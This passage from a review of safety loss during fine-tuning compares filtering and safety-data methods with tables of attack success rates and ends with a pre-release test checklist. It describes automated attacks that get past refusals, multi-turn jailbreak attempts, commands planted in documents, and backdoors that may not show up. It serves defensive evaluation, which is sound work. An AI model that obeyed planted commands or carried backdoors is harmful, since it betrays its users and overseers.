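| Model | Data | Before tuning | After tuning on all the data | After tuning on the filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Alpaca | 7.4% | 20.0% | 8.7% |
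| Llama 3 8B | Dolly | 7.4% | 75.7% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Alpaca | 9.5% | 47.9% | 19.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dolly | 9.5% | 73.4% | 34.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Alpaca | 8.9% | 54.9% | 16.8% |

(They also tested Qwen on Dolly, but two rows of those results exactly repeat rows for Llama 3, probably by mistake.)

Filtering nearly restored Llama 3's original safety when the model was tuned on Alpaca, but left a serious problem when it was tuned on Dolly. Training on fewer examples can't explain the improvement, because a weaker filter that removed the same number usually helped much less. But a filter that removes long, open-ended answers could easily make a chat model less useful, and Zhang and colleagues can't rule this out because they report no task scores.

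Reddy and colleagues measured both. Their table includes a control that removes a random 20% of Tulu 3 and a filter that uses a language model to rate each example's content. The figures are success rates for an automated attack meant to get past the tuned models' refusals.

| Model | All data | Random removal | Model judge | Gradient filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
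| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

The gradient filter did best on every model, though success rates for the three small models stayed above 30%. The "up to 22%" in the paper's abstract is the relative reduction for Qwen, from 47.7% to 37.0%. Judging examples by their content barely helped the small models, which would make sense if the risky examples look harmless.

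The filter had little effect on task performance. Llama 3.1 8B's score went from 29.3 to 31.6 on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), from 66.9 to 66.1 on IFEval and from 68.5 to 67.5 on GSM8K. Qwen's IFEval score appears to have risen by nine points, but removing data at random raised it by eight, and scores varied widely between runs on the full data. Scoring the whole collection took only about an hour on eight H100 GPUs.

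The filter also removed about 40% of the examples from two sources of safety data, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix. Refusals may resemble harmful answers on this measure because both respond to the same kinds of request. Exempting safety data from the filter would be a simple variation to test.

### Adding safety examples back

The alternative is to keep the task data and mix in safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals. DataRx chooses these by comparing the model's own answer to each harmful request with the refusal in the safety dataset. It prefers examples where the model's answer is furthest from refusing, so that the added examples cover requests the model still handles badly. The table shows harmful answers averaged over the seven tasks, with one safety example for every 100 task examples.

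| Safety data added | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, chosen by DataRx | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
| Aegis, random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, chosen by DataRx | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

The choice of dataset mattered more than the selection method. Random examples from Aegis, another safety dataset, beat carefully chosen ones from BeaverTails on two of the three models. The comparison with random selection also favours DataRx, because DataRx considers only refusals of harmful requests, while random selection draws from the whole dataset. A developer who already has clean refusals to choose from would gain less from DataRx.

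Zhang and colleagues report that task accuracy generally stayed within about two points. For instance, Llama 3 scored 66.2 on GSM8K both with and without random Aegis examples, and on the medical questions it scored 62.7 with them and 62.4 without. DataRx's own task scores are less reliable. For Llama 3 and Qwen, the paper lists the same accuracies for both safety datasets on six of the seven tasks, probably because of a copying error. The clearer drawback is again over-refusal, which generally rose as harmful answers fell.

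Training settings also affect how much safety a model loses. Raising the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.0002 improved accuracy on most tasks but weakened refusals considerably. Qi and colleagues had also found more damage with higher learning rates and smaller batches. A developer who chooses settings by task accuracy alone may pick the ones that most damage safety.

Any fine-tuning of a safety-trained model can cause this loss of safety behaviour. FLAN, T0 and OPT-IML were unaffected only because their base models had no safety training to lose. For a safety-trained model, the evidence supports using a moderate learning rate and a small set of clean, varied refusals, and also filtering open-ended data.

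### Checks before release

The developer should run these checks on the exact version that users will receive, and on the model it started from:

1. Send both models the same harmful requests, phrased as questions and as instructions, with the system prompt that the product will use. Include attempts to get past refusals, some of them spread over several turns.
2. Send harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and count the refusals. Without this check, a model that refuses everything would look perfectly safe.
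3. Put irrelevant commands into documents for the model to translate, summarise or classify, and count how often it obeys them. If it can use software tools, check what it does as well as what it writes.
4. Measure accuracy on the intended tasks and on a few unrelated ones, so that any cost of the safety measures is visible.
5. Trace every dataset to its source. For one of doubtful origin, tune a copy of the model without it and compare the two, remembering that a backdoor may not show up in either set of answers.
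6. Read a sample of replies by hand. Bianchi and colleagues' automatic scorer rated some perfectly helpful answers as harmful because its training data contained only hostile questions.

The developer should set acceptable limits before seeing the results and repeat the training with several random seeds if the budget allows. If a model gives no harmful answers to 330 independent test requests, its true rate of harmful answers to requests of that kind could still be about 0.9%, because the 95% upper limit is roughly 3/n after n trials without a failure. At that rate, a million such requests would produce about 9,000 harmful answers. The developer should repeat the checks after any later tuning, even on harmless data.
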